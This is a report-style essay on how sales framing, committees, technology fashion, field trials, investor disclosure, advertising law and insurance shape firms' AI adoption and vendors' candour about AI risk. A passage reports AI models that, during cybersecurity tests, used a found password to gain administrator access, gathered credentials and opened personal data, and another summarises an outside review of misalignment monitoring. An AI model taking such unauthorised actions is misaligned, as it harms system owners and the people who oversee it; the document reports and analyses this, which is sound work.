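Most experiments on framing measured one person answering alone. That is close to how the accountancy practice makes decisions, since a partner who believes a vendor's claim could sign up the same afternoon. In a large company, the purchase also has to satisfy a committee, a budget holder, a lawyer and the procurement rules, any of which can weaken or strengthen the effect of a frame.

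### What a committee does to a frame

In Kühberger's review, 41% of people chose the certain option in the disease problem under one description and 63% under the other. If a vendor's pitch had an effect of that size, 41% of managers would approve an AI product after a neutral presentation and 63% after the pitch. If five of these managers sat on a committee and voted independently, the voting rule alone would make a large difference to the outcome.

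| Who decides | Chance of approval after a neutral presentation | Chance of approval after the pitch | Effect of the pitch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One manager | 41% | 63% | 22 points |
| A majority of the five | 33% | 73% | 40 points |
| All five, each with a veto | 1% | 10% | 9 points |

A majority vote nearly doubles the effect of framing, and giving every member a veto cuts it by more than half. A lawyer who can refuse to sign, or a procurement form that requires a measured error rate, works like a veto.

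Committee members influence one another. CREST's *Cyber security decisions* describes a game in which groups choose how to protect an organisation, and reports that outspokenness and seniority clearly affected the decisions. If a vendor has already influenced the most senior member, the rest of the committee may follow.

Budgets and forms can also make a framing harder to change. Once the finance department has set aside money for AI, a committee will probably discuss which product to buy without asking whether it needs one. If the procurement form only has a box for whether the vendor has a safety policy, the next manager may read a tick there as proof that somebody checked. These effects are plausible, but there is much less evidence for them than for the effects of framing on individuals.

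### How managers think about risk

In decision theory, a manager weighs each possible outcome by its probability. March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, compared this ideal with studies of real executives. They found that the executives were quite insensitive to probability estimates and that their decisions depended heavily on which performance target they were focusing on. The executives also drew a sharp line between taking risks, which they saw as part of the job, and gambling.

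Shapira later reported a survey of 700 managers in *Risk Taking*. The managers imagined scenarios instead of estimating probabilities, and they cared a great deal about staying in control and avoiding particularly dangerous results.

Such managers may therefore make little use of the news that a vendor has halved its error rate from 2% to 1%, whereas a story about a rival that cut its costs gives them a scenario. Advice to have someone check the output may also appeal to them because it makes an unreliable product sound like a risk they control. Neither study covered AI, so these are inferences, but they suggest that publishing an error rate won't be enough to make a manager act on it.

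### Threats and opportunities

How managers label an issue also affects how they respond to it. In *Discerning threats and opportunities*, Jackson and Dutton (1988) first identified the characteristics that managers associate with threats and with opportunities. They then showed in an experiment that these characteristics lead managers to see an issue as one or the other. Managers were more sensitive to signs of threat than to signs of opportunity.

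In *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber (2001) studied how labelling an issue a threat or an opportunity affects what an organisation does. Threats affected organisations' actions as earlier theories predicted, but opportunities did not.

A consultancy that presents delay as a threat is using a stronger label than one that presents AI as an opportunity, which may help to explain why the risk-of-inaction frame is popular. But a lawyer who warns about leaked client records is also describing a threat, so the bias towards threats favours whoever describes a danger that managers recognise, who isn't always the seller.

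George et al. (2006) argue that managers who can't decide which label fits will start several separate responses to suit both interpretations. A company might launch an AI pilot to avoid falling behind and write an AI policy to look careful, without connecting the two. If this theory is right, the result would be firms whose controls exist on paper but barely affect how staff use AI.

Starbuck (1983), in *Organizations as Action Generators*, argued that organisations mostly act without reflection and then create threats and opportunities to justify what they have done. If that is right, a director decides to buy an AI system first and looks for a reassuring report afterwards. The report changes the memo to the board but not the decision, although the memo may still persuade the lawyer to stop asking questions.

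### What a company gets for following fashion

Wang (2010), in *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, describes the results of his study "Chasing the Hottest IT". His team had found that press coverage of many business technologies between 1971 and 2002 peaked sharply and soon fell, much like coverage of clothes. He wanted to know what companies gained by following these fashions.

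He selected 109 companies from the Fortune 500 lists of 1994 to 2003. All had appeared on *Fortune*'s lists of America's most admired companies and had answered an annual survey about their budgets for eight technologies that had been fashionable, such as e-commerce, data warehouses and customer relationship management. To measure how closely the press linked a company with a fashionable technology, he counted the articles that mentioned both the company and a technology whose popularity was rising at the time. He measured performance by adding the returns on assets, equity and sales.

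| Outcome | When the press linked the company with the technology 1% more often | When the company invested $1 million more in it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reputation score the next year | 0.52% higher | 0.66 points higher, on a scale of 1 to 10 |
| Chief executive's salary and bonus the next year | 0.27% higher | About $45,000 higher |
| Company's performance | No better or worse | Lower the next year, better by the third |

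Companies gained reputation from being mentioned in the press alongside a fashionable technology, even when they hadn't invested in it. At the rates found, a chief executive on $2 million whose company was mentioned 10% more often alongside such a technology would earn about $54,000 more the next year. Chief executives whose companies invested in the technology were also paid more, regardless of how the company performed. Companies that engaged with a technology after its peak gained no reputation from it.

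The figure of 0.66 points per $1 million can't hold for large sums, since about $14 million would lift a company from the bottom of the scale to the top. The whole study is also observational. A growing company may get more press, buy more software and pay its chief executive more because it is growing. Measuring the outcomes a year later reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Staw and Epstein's *What Bandwagons Bring* (2000) found much the same for management methods. Companies associated with quality programmes, teams and staff empowerment performed no better economically, but people admired them more and thought them more innovative and better managed, and their chief executives earned more. Wang is more positive about technology. Most of the eight innovations he studied became ordinary parts of the companies' systems, and he advises managers to take fashion seriously.

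These results suggest that managers have an incentive to believe good news about AI. A manager who adopts AI while it is fashionable can expect approval within a year, though the company may not benefit until the third. A six-month test would delay that approval, so the manager has a reason to welcome a vendor's assurance that the test is unnecessary. Like the standard security products that Grigg described, the assurance also protects the manager from blame if the system fails. The manager may not notice this incentive.

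The incentive has limits. Kellogg Insight's *How Risk Aversion Motivates Executives* describes research by Matsa and Gormley on executives whose pay and careers depended on their company's survival, which gave them good reason to avoid anything that could destroy it. So executives are more likely to accept reassurance about small, scattered harms, such as invented figures in some letters, than about a risk that could sink the company. In the accountancy practice, the partners own the business and no magazine ranks it. They would pay for the mistakes themselves, so they have less reason than a hired executive to welcome a comforting story.

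### Security budgets and quiet years

Security spending is a useful comparison because its cost is visible at once and its benefit appears only when an attack comes. Jalali, Siegel and Madnick (2018), in *Decision-making and biases in cybersecurity capability development*, built a computer game around this problem. Each player ran a company for five simulated years and could spend up to 5% of the IT budget on each of prevention, detection and recovery. Players saw the company's profits and could change their spending every simulated year. Five attacks hit the company during the five years.

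The researchers recruited 38 professionals at a cybersecurity conference, with an average of 15 years' experience, and 29 master's students with none. Each participant played as many runs as they liked in ten minutes with attacks at fixed times and another ten with attacks at random times, for a total of 1,479 complete runs. Players who invested early made less profit at first but much more once the attacks began.

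The researchers found no evidence that the professionals did better than the students at either level. With groups this small, they would probably have missed even a large advantage, up to about 0.7 standard deviations. The professionals who played more runs reached higher best scores, which Jalali and colleagues take as a sign of learning. Some of the difference may arise because playing more often gives more chances of a high score.

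A larger study, *The best laid plans or lack thereof* (2021), supports the same conclusion. It used 208 sessions of a tabletop security game with 948 players, including security experts, risk analysts and board members. No group of experts made significantly better decisions than anyone else.

The two games show why reassurance might be hard to resist, but neither tested a sales message, so they can't show that reassurance reduces security budgets. Jalali and colleagues point out that a company that detects no attacks has little motivation to invest. If someone has told its managers that the risk is small, each year without a detected attack seems to confirm it. Security chiefs seem less comfortable. Jalali and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by ServiceNow, which sells software for handling such incidents, in which only 19% of security chiefs were confident that their company could deal with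 an attack effectively.

### Trials that changed what firms believed about AI

There is better evidence on AI, because economists have started to run randomised trials inside large surveys of firms. *Innovation without Borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) used a survey by the European Central Bank and the European Commission to ask 3,316 firms in 12 countries what share of similar firms had invested in AI, both at home and in Germany, France and Italy. Half the firms then received the true figures.

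Most firms had guessed too low, by an average of 14 percentage points for their own country. Those that received the figures planned to put 10.13% of their investment over the next 12 months into AI, compared with 8.33% among the others. The difference came from news about domestic firms, as news about foreign firms had no clear effect.

Suppose a firm believes that 15% of similar firms at home have invested in AI, then learns that the true figure is 29%. The researchers estimate that firms moved about a third of the way towards the new information, so this firm's estimate would rise to about 20%. Each percentage point increase in a firm's estimate added 0.57 points to the share of investment it planned to put into AI, so this firm would plan to raise that share by nearly 3 points.

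These firms received accurate information from a neutral source. If the firm had instead read Appalach AI's "82% Invest" and given it the same weight, its estimate would have risen to 38% and its planned AI share by about 13 points. No one has tested whether firms trust a vendor's figure as much as a central bank's, and the relationship may not hold for a figure so far from the firm's own estimate. But the trial shows that changing firms' beliefs about their rivals can change their own plans, which gives vendors a reason to influence those beliefs.

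The trial also complicates the idea that firms are frightened into buying AI. The British AI users whom DSIT interviewed believed that most businesses already used it, but the typical European firm in the trial underestimated how many did. Correcting that underestimate moved the firm towards adopting AI, as vendors want.

An earlier trial by some of the same researchers had a different result. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) gave about half of roughly 3,000 Italian firms the true figures for their competitors' use of AI and robots. Plans to adopt robots rose by 6.7 percentage points, but plans to adopt AI did not change significantly, though the researchers can't rule out a modest effect.

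Firms can easily announce plans and then drop them, so the most valuable trial is one that went back to the firms later. According to the registration for *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024), one group of German firms was to read in June 2024 about studies that found large productivity gains from generative AI, and another about other firms' use of AI. *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) reports that both messages made firms think AI was more productive but did not make them less uncertain about it. A year later, firms were more likely to have adopted AI if the person who read the message had a lot of authority over decisions. This supports the idea that a message to an organisation can fail to reach anyone who can act on it.

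Optimistic messages about AI seem to have less effect on people who have already heard them. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, showed 2,000 American and British managers one of three two-minute videos. The video about productivity gains had no significant average effect on whether managers intended to adopt or recommend AI. More than 70% of the managers already felt positive about AI before watching. The video about job losses reduced those intentions by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, which put about two-thirds of its viewers below the average for managers who watched a neutral video.

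This fits Jackson and Dutton's finding that managers are more sensitive to threats. But the managers weren't afraid for their firms' data, and the result shouldn't be read as a response to safety warnings. The productivity video did make managers with little experience of AI more willing to recommend the technology. In Maani and colleagues' trials, too, the least knowledgeable people were the easiest to persuade.

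A trial among German tax advisers comes closest to the accountancy practice. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs About Bots*, found that firms underestimated how much of their work AI could automate. After the researchers corrected them, firms expected higher productivity and reported greater intentions to adopt AI and train staff, but did not change their short-run hiring plans.

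### What managers say made them adopt

When researchers ask managers why they adopt AI, they often mention rivals. People interviewed for *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (2025) described the stress of seeing competitors announce successes and of being asked "what are you doing in the regard of AI?" One said companies were responding to a push when they should have been looking for good uses. Recruiters in *Resume-ing Control* (2026) described using AI as necessary to stay in work, with one saying, "If you're not using it, you're gonna die."

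Independent surveys also find less dramatic motives. OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026), which covers a non-representative sample of more than 2,000 small firms in 12 countries, reports that efficiency and growth are the key reasons for adopting digital tools in general. In the survey that Britain's DSIT commissioned from two research companies, one of the main barriers to adopting AI was that firms had not identified a need for it. Such a firm may have looked and found nothing worth buying, though a vendor might call it a laggard.

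Surveys backed by sellers tend to put this differently. Enterprise Nation, a small-business network, produced *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs* in partnership with Google, Sage, Dell and Square. The survey covered a representative sample of 1,320 firms, so the figures may be sound. But the foreword says that too many small businesses "are being left behind", and a survey of adoption can't support that judgement without evidence on whether the non-users would have gained.

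The OECD ran a survey with Boston Consulting Group and the business school INSEAD in 2022 and 2023. It covered only firms already using AI, so it is suited to studying how adopters behave but can't explain why other firms had not adopted AI.

Managers in these studies talk about rivals, efficiency and growth, but sellers may still have influenced them. A manager who hears at a vendor's event about a competitor's success will probably report it as competition. The clearest statements that a seller's reassurance mattered still come from the two lawyers in LLRX's review, one of whom was explaining himself to a court.

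### Use without a decision, and controls without a reader

An organisation's use of AI can outpace its controls even if nobody has offered reassurance about the risks. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of adoption surveys, reports that about 18% of American firms used AI, compared with about 41% of workers. Part of this gap arises because large firms employ more people and are more likely to use AI. Some of the rest may come from staff using tools that no manager chose, in which case there was no meeting where someone could have raised the risks.

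The recruiters in *Resume-ing Control* show how this happens. One insisted that the firm used AI less than others did to assess applications, but also described using AI to create material for assessing candidates. Several used AI to summarise interviews, and the summaries often went straight to more senior people. This would satisfy a rule that a human must make the hiring decision, even though the human had read only what the AI selected.

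Firms that have controls on AI also seem to use it more. In Merritt and colleagues' survey, managers whose firms had clearer AI policies were keener to adopt AI and recommend it. Clear rules may make people more confident, or firms that are already keen on AI may write rules sooner. The OECD found that secure integration of AI into small firms' work was still uneven.

Very little is known about what boards discuss. The MIT-led study looked at the risks that the largest companies acknowledge in public, which may differ from the risks their boards debate.

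### Competition, costs and real benefits

Firms may be adopting AI because it works, regardless of how it is framed. *The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) compared changes over time in Italian firms that adopted AI with changes in other firms. Adopters became more productive and profitable and shifted towards white-collar staff, with no detectable change in total employment. They also expected to raise their prices by less than other firms did, which suggests that AI was reducing their costs. The method can't fully rule out that firms that were about to improve anyway were more likely to adopt AI.

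British results are more modest. Technopolis Group, which worked on the government's survey, reports that 75% of businesses using AI saw better productivity, but 77% had not yet seen a measurable rise in revenue. Both figures are based on the firms' own assessments.

A firm's ability to use AI also affects whether it adopts it. Large British firms are about 10 percentage points more likely to use AI than smaller ones, and *More than plug and play* (2026) notes that this gap has persisted while the tools became cheaper and easier to use. One leading explanation is that adoption depends on a firm's skills and organisation. Sales messages are probably not the main cause of the lasting gap, because small firms hear them too.

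The effect of competition is harder to separate from that of framing. In the trial by Baumann and colleagues, beliefs about other domestic firms had a stronger effect in markets not dominated by a few companies, which fits a fear of falling behind. But firms could also have assumed that AI was probably worth having if similar businesses were paying for it. A consultant's message that everyone is adopting AI, which is sometimes true, appeals to both motives.

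These explanations account well for why firms buy AI, but much less well for how carefully firms check it afterwards. Two practices might buy the same assistant for the same sound commercial reasons, yet one might read every letter it writes while the other reads one in ten. A reassuring narrative can probably influence how much a firm checks more than whether it buys.

### From a message to a loss

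A reassuring message costs a business money only if it changes a belief, that belief changes a decision or how much checking the business does, and that change causes a loss. The evidence for these steps gets weaker from first to last.

| Step | Best evidence | What it establishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Message changes belief | The trials with individuals, and those by Baumann and colleagues and Menkhoff with firms | Cause and effect, but the firms heard accurate news about productivity and rivals, with no reassurance about risk |
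| Belief changes adoption | The same two trials with firms | Cause and effect for plans, and for actual adoption in Germany where the reader had authority |
| Belief reduces checking | The survey by Lee and colleagues, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters | Correlation in the survey. The recruiters' experiment varied how good the AI was, and left claims about it alone |
| Less checking causes losses | Executives' own estimates of losses | Neither cause nor size |
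| Message causes losses | None | Nothing yet |

Fewer firms are affected at each step between hearing a message and losing money. If a message changes beliefs in 30% of firms, a third of those firms check less as a result, and a tenth of these lose money because of it, then only 1% of the firms that heard the message lose money this way. For a vendor with 10,000 customers, that is 100 businesses, which is serious, but no single customer could trace its loss to a sentence on a website.

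A study of the whole chain could borrow most of its parts from the existing trials. Researchers would recruit small firms about to choose an AI assistant and randomly divide them into three groups. One group could read the calming description of the Federal Reserve Banks' figure on accuracy problems, and another the alarming one. Both descriptions are true, so the researchers wouldn't have to deceive firms, which would be unethical. The third group would get a measured error rate for the product.

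The researchers would then ask the firm's decision-maker how many letters in 100 they expected to contain an error, and record what the firm bought and what rules it set for checking. Some weeks later they would plant errors in the assistant's drafts, count how many the staff caught, and remove the rest before any letter reached a client. After a year they would count complaints, refunds and insurance claims. Cullen and colleagues hope to do something similar by surveying their Italian firms again and linking the answers to tax and customs records.

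The planted errors are important because they reduce the number of firms the study needs. If one group caught 90% of them and another 80%, the researchers would need about 200 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even with a single planted error per firm. If they waited for real losses, and these struck 2% of firms in one group and 3% in the other, they would need about 3,800 firms in each group for the same chance.

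Researchers could try the design first in a game, where mistakes do no harm. *Threats & Trade-offs* (Stsiampkouskaya, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which players run a start-up and must choose between spending on security and innovation. A vendor could go further by showing groups of its own customers different versions of its sales page and counting how often each group opened the sources behind the assistant's answers.

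## What makes companies speak more plainly about risk

The vendor in the earlier example stops making a false claim once its chance of exposure passes 10%. Investor disclosure rules, advertising law, insurance and outside testing can change that threshold. Most of them inform investors, regulators and underwriters before a buyer like the accountancy practice.

### What companies must tell investors

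Companies listed on American stock exchanges file a yearly report called Form 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). One section must describe the most significant risks to the company or its shares. Leaving one out can lead to a fine, a shareholder lawsuit or criminal charges, while adding a warning does the company little harm. A company therefore has more reason to admit risk in this report than in an advertisement.

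Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 of these reports, from over 7,000 companies, for words such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies that mentioned AI in the risk section rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. About a quarter mentioned AI in the section describing their business, and 26% listed it as a risk without describing it as part of their business.

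That growth could mean that companies had become more worried, or that their lawyers had learned to add a paragraph about AI. To find out what the warnings contained, the researchers read 444 sentences from 50 companies' reports for 2024. The average report had 11 sentences about legal risks, eight about competition and five about harms such as cyberattacks, bias and unreliable output. Some of the competitive warnings were about adopting AI too slowly, so the risk-of-inaction frame appears even in risk disclosures.

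Much of the wording was vague. Meta told investors that "there can be no assurance" that AI would improve its products, which is true of almost any investment. The largest technology companies tended to blame possible harm on other people's misuse or faulty data, and rarely on their own systems. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment fund, was franker, admitting that nobody there could fully validate how the AI it uses reaches its results. The finding about growth is much firmer than the one about quality, because the researchers did not measure how common the boilerplate was and 50 companies is a small sample.

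Pressure from regulators seems to make companies write more. The SEC has warned companies against "AI-washing", meaning exaggerated claims about AI, and has charged some, including the restaurant-technology firm Presto Automation. *Constructing Legitimacy Through AI Disclosure* (Sage, 2025) compared the filings of 100 companies and found that those in heavily scrutinised sectors wrote more about AI and emphasised risk more. Those sectors may simply have more AI risk to report. Companies also wrote more about cybersecurity after the SEC issued guidance on it, but researchers disagree about whether the disclosures became more useful.

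### What the largest companies acknowledge

The MIT-led study of October 2026 looked beyond compulsory filings. Saeri and colleagues collected 539 public documents from the 100 largest listed companies in the world and a random 100 from the next 900, including an annual report from every company. They used a language model to find passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and people checked every classification. A company only had to recognise that a risk existed, even if it did nothing about it.

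Even so, 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none (plausible range 54% to 70%). The researchers based this estimate on the top 100 and a random sample of 100 from the other 900, counting each sampled company as nine. Their results imply that about 35 of the sampled companies acknowledged at least one risk.

| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged it | Among the five that the expert panel judged most severe? |
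| --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination | 41% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | Yes |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | No |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | No |
| False information | 16% | Yes |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | No |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | Yes |
| Racing at the expense of safety | 0% | Yes |
| Concentration of power | 0% | Yes |

Only 6% mentioned overreliance, the risk that a reassuring sales pitch is most likely to increase. Companies that the experts held most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it.

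Thirteen of the 100 largest companies develop general-purpose AI. Eleven of them (85%) acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system acts against the aims of the people who design or use it. One possible reason is that discrimination law is decades old and companies have a settled way of writing about it, whereas a vendor that mentions misalignment is admitting that its product might not follow instructions. The study did not test this explanation. With only 13 companies, one more acknowledgement would have raised the 15% to 23%. The sample included companies such as Google, Meta and Alibaba but left out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which were not listed on a stock exchange. Anthropic, at least, has written a good deal about misalignment.

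The study measured what companies publish, so it may have missed firms that manage AI carefully but publish nothing about it. The researchers emailed 178 companies and asked them to correct any errors, but only 16 replied. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design, and the sample includes some of the MIT group's other funders. The researchers say that none of the funders influenced the results.

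The figures of 43% for American filers and 38% for the world's largest companies are not directly comparable, because the two studies counted different things as mentions of AI risk. A company that warned only about the cost of complying with AI laws would count in the first study but probably not in the second.

### What Anthropic told investors and customers

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus is the most extreme case of candour towards investors. Ortutay notes that the company has long courted business customers by stressing how careful it is. But in early September, shortly before the filing, it also promoted new models by saying their safeguards would intervene less often. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions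 per session for some users. This may have been a real improvement, because customers had complained that earlier versions refused legitimate requests.

Investors heard much more about how the safeguards could fail. Mills reports that four Anthropic models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also warned that AI could work faster than human reviewers can monitor, and that its models' abilities could grow faster than its safety measures.

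Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic told investors its agents could expose it to large claims if they caused harm while acting for users. It was unclear who would be responsible and how far Anthropic's contracts would protect it. The warning also bears directly on small firms, such as a practice where a partner is thinking of letting an agent pay the bills.

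Both messages can be true, since a company can be more careful than its rivals and still sell something it cannot fully control. They differ in emphasis largely because of the disclosure rules for investors. Anthropic's staff also made it difficult for the company to stay silent. Before the filing, The State of AI, a commentary site, pointed out that underplaying the danger would contradict what one of the company's research leads had already said in public.

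Chakravorti suggests a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", for the people who bear the harm. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law already requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects. He would add an account of who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it, which would be more useful to a buyer than most of the prospectus.

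### The law on misleading claims

Advertising law protects customers more directly. The FTC requires companies to have evidence before they make objective claims, and this rule has led to several settlements over AI. Texas's settlement with Pieces followed similar reasoning under state law. The larger cases against AI developers began only this autumn, and no court has ruled on them.

| Case | What the authorities allege | Where it stands |
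| --- | --- | --- |
| Evolv (2024) | It claimed that its AI scanners found weapons and ignored harmless items, but they missed weapons in schools and flagged ordinary belongings | Settled. Evolv may not make unsupported claims, and some schools could cancel their contracts |
| IntelliVision (2024) | It claimed that its face recognition had no racial or gender bias, without the evidence to support this | Settled. It may not misrepresent its accuracy or bias |
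| Workado (2025) | It advertised 98% accuracy for a tool that scored 53% in a test | Settled. It needs reliable evidence for any such claim |
| FTC inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) | Possible breaches of consumer protection law, with no formal accusation | The FTC has demanded documents and testimony |
| Eight states against OpenAI (2026) | It misled consumers about the safety of ChatGPT | Filed on October 14, with no ruling |

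The three settlements show that the FTC can act when a company advertises a number or makes an absolute promise. In the Evolv case, the FTC said a scanner had missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. In the IntelliVision case, it said the company had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions it advertised.

None of the three companies paid a fine, so getting caught cost them little compared with the $200,000 in the earlier example. An FTC order makes further false claims more expensive, and LifeLock paid $100 million for violating its order. But a company that has never been under an order can still risk a first false claim. The FTC also has little power over vague praise, so a vendor could replace "98% accurate" with "trusted by professionals".

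In Britain, the advertising code requires marketers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish them. The code covers advertisements aimed at businesses and claims on a company's own website, so it would apply to a vendor selling an assistant to the accountancy practice. The Advertising Standards Authority, which enforces the code, can have an advertisement withdrawn and publish its ruling, but it cannot impose fines. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, but a practice that buys software for its work is not a consumer under that law.

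The FTC's current inquiry could show what the companies knew when they made their claims, which outsiders usually can't find out. In *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, Curi (2026) reports that the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each on October 14. According to her source, the demands cover marketing materials as well as records of security incidents and safeguards. Investigators could then compare an advertisement with test results from the same month. On October 26 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The agency uses such demands to gather evidence before any lawsuit, and the inquiry may end without one.

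Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI let people believe ChatGPT had been adequately tested for safety while the company undermined safety for profit, according to AP's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They also allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves. The states want penalties, damages and changes to the product, and some want limits on AI models that improve themselves, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

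OpenAI replies that it has built in protections for children, such as parental controls and reminders to take a break. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, so the allegations may all concern earlier versions. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

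A similar campaign against Meta ended in August with an $18 billion settlement and stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. A company that has to pay for a safeguard has good reason to want its rivals to pay for it too, so one settlement can lead a company to lobby for a general rule. But these cases concern children and chatbots, and they may not lead a vendor of accounting software to change what its website says.

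### What insurers exclude, and what they ask

An insurer that covers AI mistakes pays when a company's reassurances turn out to be false, so it has a reason to check them before offering coverage. In November 2025, however, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet.

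From January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance market, offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. General liability mostly covers injuries, damaged property and harm from advertising. For the accountancy practice, professional liability matters more, because it pays when bad advice costs a client money. If that policy had an exclusion like Berkley's, the insurer might not cover a claim over a letter with an invented tax threshold, even if a partner had read the letter before it was sent.

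Insurers' main difficulty is that one AI failure can affect many customers at once. Suppose that 10,000 practices each have a 1% chance of a $50,000 claim in a year. If their mistakes are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims, costing $5 million, and will hardly ever see more than 130. If instead all 10,000 use the same assistant, and there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update gives them all the same wrong threshold, the average cost is still $5 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $500 million in the other. An insurer may therefore exclude AI claims more because they would arrive together than because the product fails often.

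Insurers that do offer cover want measurements. Armilla, a Canadian company that launched a policy with Lloyd's of London insurers in 2025, assesses an AI model before covering it and pays if the model's performance later drops well below the starting level. A drop from 95% correct answers to 85% could qualify for a payout. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links cover to an audit against its own standard, which includes reliability, security and data protection. A certifier tied to insurance has a partner that loses money when a bad product passes, unlike the seller of a website trust seal.

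A vendor has to answer an underwriter's questions more exactly than a customer's, because a false answer can void the policy. But the underwriter's file is private, so the partners could ask the vendor whether it has AI cover, what the limit is and what error rate the insurer measured. Before they start using the assistant, they should also ask their own insurer in writing whether it covers AI-assisted work. An exclusion can discourage disclosure, because a firm that expects to lose cover may prefer not to mention the assistant.

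### METR's review of Anthropic

Outsiders can test an assistant's answers, but they can't test whether a developer's internal monitoring works unless the company lets them see it. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on catastrophic risk. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, says the report covers three kinds of danger: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

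METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed the misalignment section and published its conclusions on October 20. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

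How long the reassurance lasts depends on why the risk is low. If good safeguards keep it low, it may stay low as the models improve, but if the models' limits keep it low, each improvement makes that less certain. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

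Sellers can still cite the review selectively. A salesperson could truthfully say that an independent reviewer agreed the risk was low, and a rival could truthfully quote "far from adequate" from the same review.

Few companies have let outsiders publish criticism of this kind, and Anthropic deserves some credit for doing so. The weakness of voluntary access is that a company with worse monitoring would have more reason to refuse it. METR also did not look at ordinary errors, so the accountancy practice can learn almost nothing about tax letters from the review.

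### When frankness becomes evidence

In its prospectus, quoted by Chakravorti, Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". The advocacy groups' lawsuit in California already relies partly on such statements.

If an honest warning adds $10,000 in expected legal costs, the vendor's cost of candour rises from $20,000 to $30,000, and false reassurance is more profitable until the chance of exposure reaches 15% instead of 10%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that fear of liability may discourage companies from acknowledging their tools' limitations. Saeri and colleagues add that companies that disclose AI risks now get little credit for it and may invite criticism, because most others say nothing.

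Liability can therefore lead a company to give investors and customers different kinds of unhelpful messages. Investors get a long list of everything that could go wrong, because leaving out a risk could expose the company to legal claims. Specific statements about a product could do the same, so customers get pleasant words that nobody could disprove. Liability also discourages measuring the error rate, because the result could end up in court.

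Confidential reporting is one way to make it easier for companies to be honest. The EU requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, which does not publish the reports. In October the Trump administration also ordered AI companies to give immediate notice of incidents and fix them. Officials may learn about a problem sooner, but customers don't, so Saeri and colleagues argue that confidential reports should supplement public ones, not replace them. They point out that a company can say publicly that its AI is vulnerable to attack without describing its defences.

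Regulators can also make disclosure less risky for each company by requiring all of them to disclose the same information. If only one vendor publishes its error rate, it may lose customers to its rivals, but if every vendor has to publish, the one with the lowest rate benefits.

### What happened when reporting became compulsory

The best evidence that disclosure can change how companies behave comes from climate policy. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies. Saeri and colleagues cite this figure from a 2021 study by Downar and others. The comparison makes it unlikely that a recession or a Europe-wide policy explains the fall, though something else particular to Britain might have contributed.

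Before that rule, climate reports had much the same faults as AI disclosures do now. Companies used different formats and terms, and chose what to include. Researchers collected the reports and showed where they fell short, a task force recommended a common framework in 2017, and international standards later incorporated it. The British result does not show that every disclosure rule will work as well. Emissions are measured in tonnes, so investors can compare them across years and companies, but there is no such measure for a paragraph about "responsible AI".

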